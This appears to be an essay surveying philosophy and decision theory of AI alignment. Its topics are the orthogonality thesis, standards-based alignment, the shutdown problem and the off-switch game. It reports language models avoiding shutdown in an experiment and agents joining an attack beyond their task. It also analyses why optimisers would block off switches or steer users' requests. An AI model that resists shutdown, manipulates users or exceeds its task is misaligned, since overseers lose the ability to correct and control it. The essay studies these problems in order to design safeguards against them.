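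Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but points out that "intelligence" and "final goals" are narrower ideas than "reason" and "morality". Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and considers him irrational. Someone who agrees with Parfit can still accept the orthogonality thesis, because the man may be very good at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

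The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for concluding that an intelligent machine will probably have a terrible goal just because it could have one. The criticism is fair, because estimating how likely bad goals are requires evidence about how developers train their systems.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction:

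1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think the premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. People can question whether a goal is worth having, so a system that far surpassed them should be able to do so too. The claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal is true only of instrumental intelligence.

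Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program that realises it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. To have these thoughts, it has to reason about the world outside the game. They see no good reason why such a program couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The program can evaluate whether winning is the best goal to have, but it must judge by its current goal because it has no other standard. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would almost always keep its current goal.

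Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and any paperclips it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will make 10¹⁷ paperclips and look after them. The maximiser then gives up its original goal because doing so produces more paperclips.

This is a good reply if the agent has one fixed goal that settles every question. Häggström admits that assuming such a goal makes part of his argument circular, and he isn't sure that people have one. If Dewey and Joas are right, people form some of their goals as they act. An AI system with several unranked goals might also change them through reflection, because no single goal would decide whether the change was an improvement. Müller and Cannon may therefore be right that some capable systems would revise their goals, but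 they give no strong reason to expect the new goals to be better for people.

### Whether an AI would drop a bad goal

An AI's goal could be irrational without the AI ever giving it up. Parfit's Tuesday man knows all the relevant facts and still books the worse operation. Häggström lists three things that would all have to be true before we could rely on a superintelligent AI to act morally:

- There are objective moral truths.
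- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends all of them, and gives the orthogonality thesis only about a 50% chance of being true. According to the essay, a mind millions of times smarter than John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and if it were really rational, it would then pursue pleasure.

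The argument depends on what "really rational" means. If it means responding correctly to what is worth wanting, a paperclip maximiser isn't really rational, but it could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, and someone could still build it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also rejects the argument, arguing that it misunderstands what follows from a link between moral judgement and motivation. Many philosophers who accept this link claim only that a moral judgement provides some motivation, which a stronger desire could outweigh.

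An AI that discovered the true morality might still be unsafe. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which morality turns out to require as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on this might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Designers therefore have reason to choose an AI's goals carefully, even if goals can be irrational and a capable AI would correct its irrational ones.

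### Standards instead of preferences

Many designers try to make an AI satisfy human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this aim, along with the assumption that people and advanced AI systems should maximise expected utility. It draws on Thornley and Petersen's defence of preferential gaps and on a 2022 result by Camara. Camara showed that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent with realistic computing power can make choices that both obey the axioms and maximise the function. The agent can approximate the maximum if it breaks the axioms, but if it obeys them it may be unable to do even that. Such an agent may therefore serve its goal better by being somewhat inconsistent.

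Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that a preference shows which option someone favours but not why. Suppose a woman prefers a blunt review of her essay to a gentle one. She may value honesty, or she may have a deadline in an hour. An assistant that knows only her preference can't tell how she would want it to review her daughter's essay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions in three stages. People judge the options by several distinct values, weigh those values against each other where they can, which may leave some options unranked, and then choose.

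A user's preferences also change, partly in response to other people and to the assistant. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences could do so by making her easier to please. Expected utility theory can't settle whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should recognise that it may not know what the user wants, let her values develop without manipulating her, and refuse to help her harm others. If she can't rank a career in law against one in poetry, it should tell her about both without pretending to know which is better.

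They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind these raters favour. Developers usually ask the raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which they would enjoy, so the ratings are evidence about a standard.

Someone still has to choose the standards. One alternative is to add up everyone's preferences, which Harsanyi's theorem seems to support. Suppose everyone obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and has the same beliefs, and the AI also obeys the axioms and prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't apply to people with gaps in their preferences, because such a person has no single utility function to include in the sum.

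Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system. For example, most users might enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, so adding up their preferences could favour building one. A negotiated standard could give the copyright holders a veto.

People may fail to agree on standards for an AI system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that each group can often run its own system without much effect on others, and that designers can sometimes use standards that people would agree to if they negotiated. But the developer then has to predict the outcome of a negotiation that never took place, and may have an interest in what that outcome is.

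Standards can also conflict within a role. When someone asks an assistant how to pick a lock, the assistant has to weigh helpfulness against possible harm. If it weighs them consistently across all requests, a utility function may still describe its choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept utility functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For those tasks, their proposal changes what the utility depends on but keeps the ordering model.

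A role itself may be unjust, like that of a prison camp guard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want standards that developers can justify to everyone affected. Justifying standards in this way takes more than instrumental rationality, because it requires a view about which reasons people should accept.

### Why an optimiser would interfere with its off switch

Training can also fail to instil the standard the designer chose, so people need to be able to switch the system off. In a 2024 paper, Thornley described the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

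Suppose an agent can block the button, leave it alone or press it. In the table, the agent gets a utility of 10 from the outcome it prefers and 4 from the other.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected utility if it prefers to keep running | Expected utility if it prefers to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the button | 10% | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Leave it alone | 50% | 7 | 7 |
| Press it | 90% | 4.6 | 9.4 |

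Leaving the button alone is never the best choice. Thornley proved a similar result without assuming all the axioms of expected utility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists his six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it likes one lottery at least as much as another, it likes a higher chance of that lottery at least as much as a lower one.
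- It doesn't care if probability moves between lotteries that it is indifferent between.
- It plans by backward induction.
- It is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button.

Given these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed when it prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses it, and to cause the pressing when it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

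Completeness isn't one of the six assumptions, but it makes the problem much harder to avoid. An agent with complete preferences leaves the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between running and shutting down. If the agent collects coins and one more becomes available while it runs, it prefers to keep running and blocks the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports Thornley's further result that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other.

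### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley's solution uses preferential gaps, in which an agent has no preference between two options and a small improvement to one doesn't create a preference. He proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It might prefer three coins in five minutes to two coins in five minutes, but have no preference between either of these and any number of coins in ten minutes. This gives it a reason to work well while it runs without giving it a reason to run for longer.

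Suppose blocking the button costs a coin however long the agent then runs. An agent that compares its plans separately for each length of run won't block the button. If blocking is free, however, the gap in its preferences between different lengths permits it to block, just as Petersen's mule may go to either the hay or the water. The choice is also usually a gamble over how long the agent will run, and a rule for comparing single histories doesn't determine how the agent should rank gambles.

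Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to choose at random between shorter and longer games. The agents moved around small grids, collected coins and could step on a button that made the game longer. Under the reward scheme, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, agents earned less if they kept choosing the same length.

Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on two measures. "Neutrality" is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent chooses each length. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that the agent collects in a game of a given length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The agents learned to score close to the maximum on both.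 This shows that the training method can work in a small grid, but it is weak evidence about an agent that could interfere with real computers.

Thorstad's main objection is that such agents give up too much performance. Suppose a short game offers at most 1 coin and a long game at most 100. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet its Usefulness is 1 because it collects everything available in each game. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues accept that their Usefulness measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

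Neutrality about how long a history lasts could cause serious problems outside a gridworld. If running out of power counts as the end of a history, a neutral delivery robot might be as willing to let its battery run flat as to recharge it. Designers could perhaps count only shutdowns by the operator, but they can't remove the problem altogether, because an agent that extended the game whenever more coins were available would have a preference about length, and so a reason to block the shutdown button.

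Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest leaving gaps in an assistant's preferences to stop it from steering its user. Suppose an assistant typically earns 9 points for a summary and 5 for a difficult proof, and tries to maximise its total over the day. It then has a reason to talk the user out of asking for proofs. If it had preferences only between days with the same sequence of requests, it would try to do each task well and have no reason to influence which task came next. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems.

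### An agent that listens

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from Thornley's theorem. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but will drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to.

A shutdown request can change the agent's preference by giving it information. Suppose the agent values running at 10, shutdown at 4 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks running has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, running is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises this estimate to 5%, running is worth −40.5, and the agent will prefer to shut down. The agent may also value complying with the request for its own sake. It would then no longer be indifferent between complying and blocking the button, so Thornley's last assumption would fail.

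Some researchers build this deference into the agent's goal. In the off-switch game, devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, a robot's goal is to satisfy its user's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to a plan being worth 10 to her and a 10% probability to it being worth −10. Carrying out the plan without asking has an expected utility of 8. Asking her first has an expected utility of 9 if she always gives the right answer, but only 7 if she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. In the second case, the robot would go ahead without asking.

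Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot in their version of the game will always defer to a fully rational user. With a user who makes mistakes, it has to account for its uncertainty about her preferences. They also show that if she has to choose between options she can't rank, a robot that assumes completeness will treat her reversals as mistakes. Letting her report that she can't rank them would help the robot learn when to defer.

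These answers work only if the AI cares about what people want, and if Bostrom is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems will care too little about human wishes. This is a reasonable demand of an argument for catastrophe, but a designer wants the off switch to work even if training has gone wrong. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. This shows that an agent can recognise a limit without respecting it, but it isn't evidence of how these agents would have responded to a shutdown request, because nobody had told them to stop.

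### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity for the shutdown instruction. If an agent adds the value of obeying to the value of its task, it will evade shutdown when the task is valuable enough. For example, it will do so if obeying is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 150. If the value of obeying is raised to 1,000, the agent will still evade shutdown for a task worth more than that.

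They therefore rank obedience first and use the task only to break ties, as in Helen's ranking of cars. The agent obeys by shutting down if the user tells it to and staying on if she tells it to stay on. No task can then justify evading shutdown. Such a ranking can be complete and transitive, so the design doesn't require gaps in the agent's preferences.

An agent that always puts obedience before useful work will sacrifice any amount of that work to make disobedience slightly less likely, like the agent that pays to remove tiny risks of death. If its options always differ even slightly in their chance of disobedience, the task will never affect what it does. The designer could tell it to ignore tiny chances of disobedience, but would then have to decide how large a chance is acceptable.

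Ranking obedience first also doesn't stop the agent from trying to influence which instruction it gets. If it would obey either instruction perfectly, the two are tied on obedience, and the agent prefers whichever is better for its task. It then has a reason to persuade the user to say "stay on". Thornley's definition of the problem does not allow this, so a designer needs another way to prevent it.

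### What to ask before calling an agent an optimiser

A modeller has to decide which options an agent is choosing between, which situations the model covers and what evidence there is about the agent's goals. An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, shows why all three matter. The researchers gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025. They avoided shutdown and kept solving problems 88–95% of the time.

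If we describe the options by how many problems the model solves, these models look like optimisers that aim to keep running. If we describe them by which instruction the model follows, the models may have put the instruction to solve problems ahead of the warning. When a user prompt told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The goal of solving as many problems as possible therefore can't explain what GPT-5 and o3 did, though it remains a possible explanation for Grok 4. Benavoli and colleagues add that most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their general instructions, than when it came from the user. A model of these agents has to account for where an instruction appears as well as its content.

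It is also unclear how far the results extend to other situations. Thorstad points out that continuing to solve maths problems wouldn't have harmed anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about shutdown requests during an emergency. But he also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar for assuming that training places no limits on what an agent will want in a new situation. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Developers have to test how well a goal carries over, preferably in situations that differ from training in the relevant respect.

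We can't identify an agent's goal from its choices alone, however many we observe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that, even if we favour simple explanations, we can't rule out the absurd possibility that a person is trying to frustrate their own preferences and doing it very well. The same problem arises with AI agents, so a modeller also needs to know what an agent's developers rewarded in training and how much computation it can use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend studying economic incentives too, and Bales has likewise called for using several kinds of model.

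Experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices. Researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they could comply with shutdown by continuing to request the next problem, and none of them then resisted. Confusion about what the experimenters wanted therefore explains at least some of the resistance better than a goal of staying on does. An experimenter could test for such a goal by giving clear instructions and separately varying how much the model would gain from finishing its task and from staying on afterwards.
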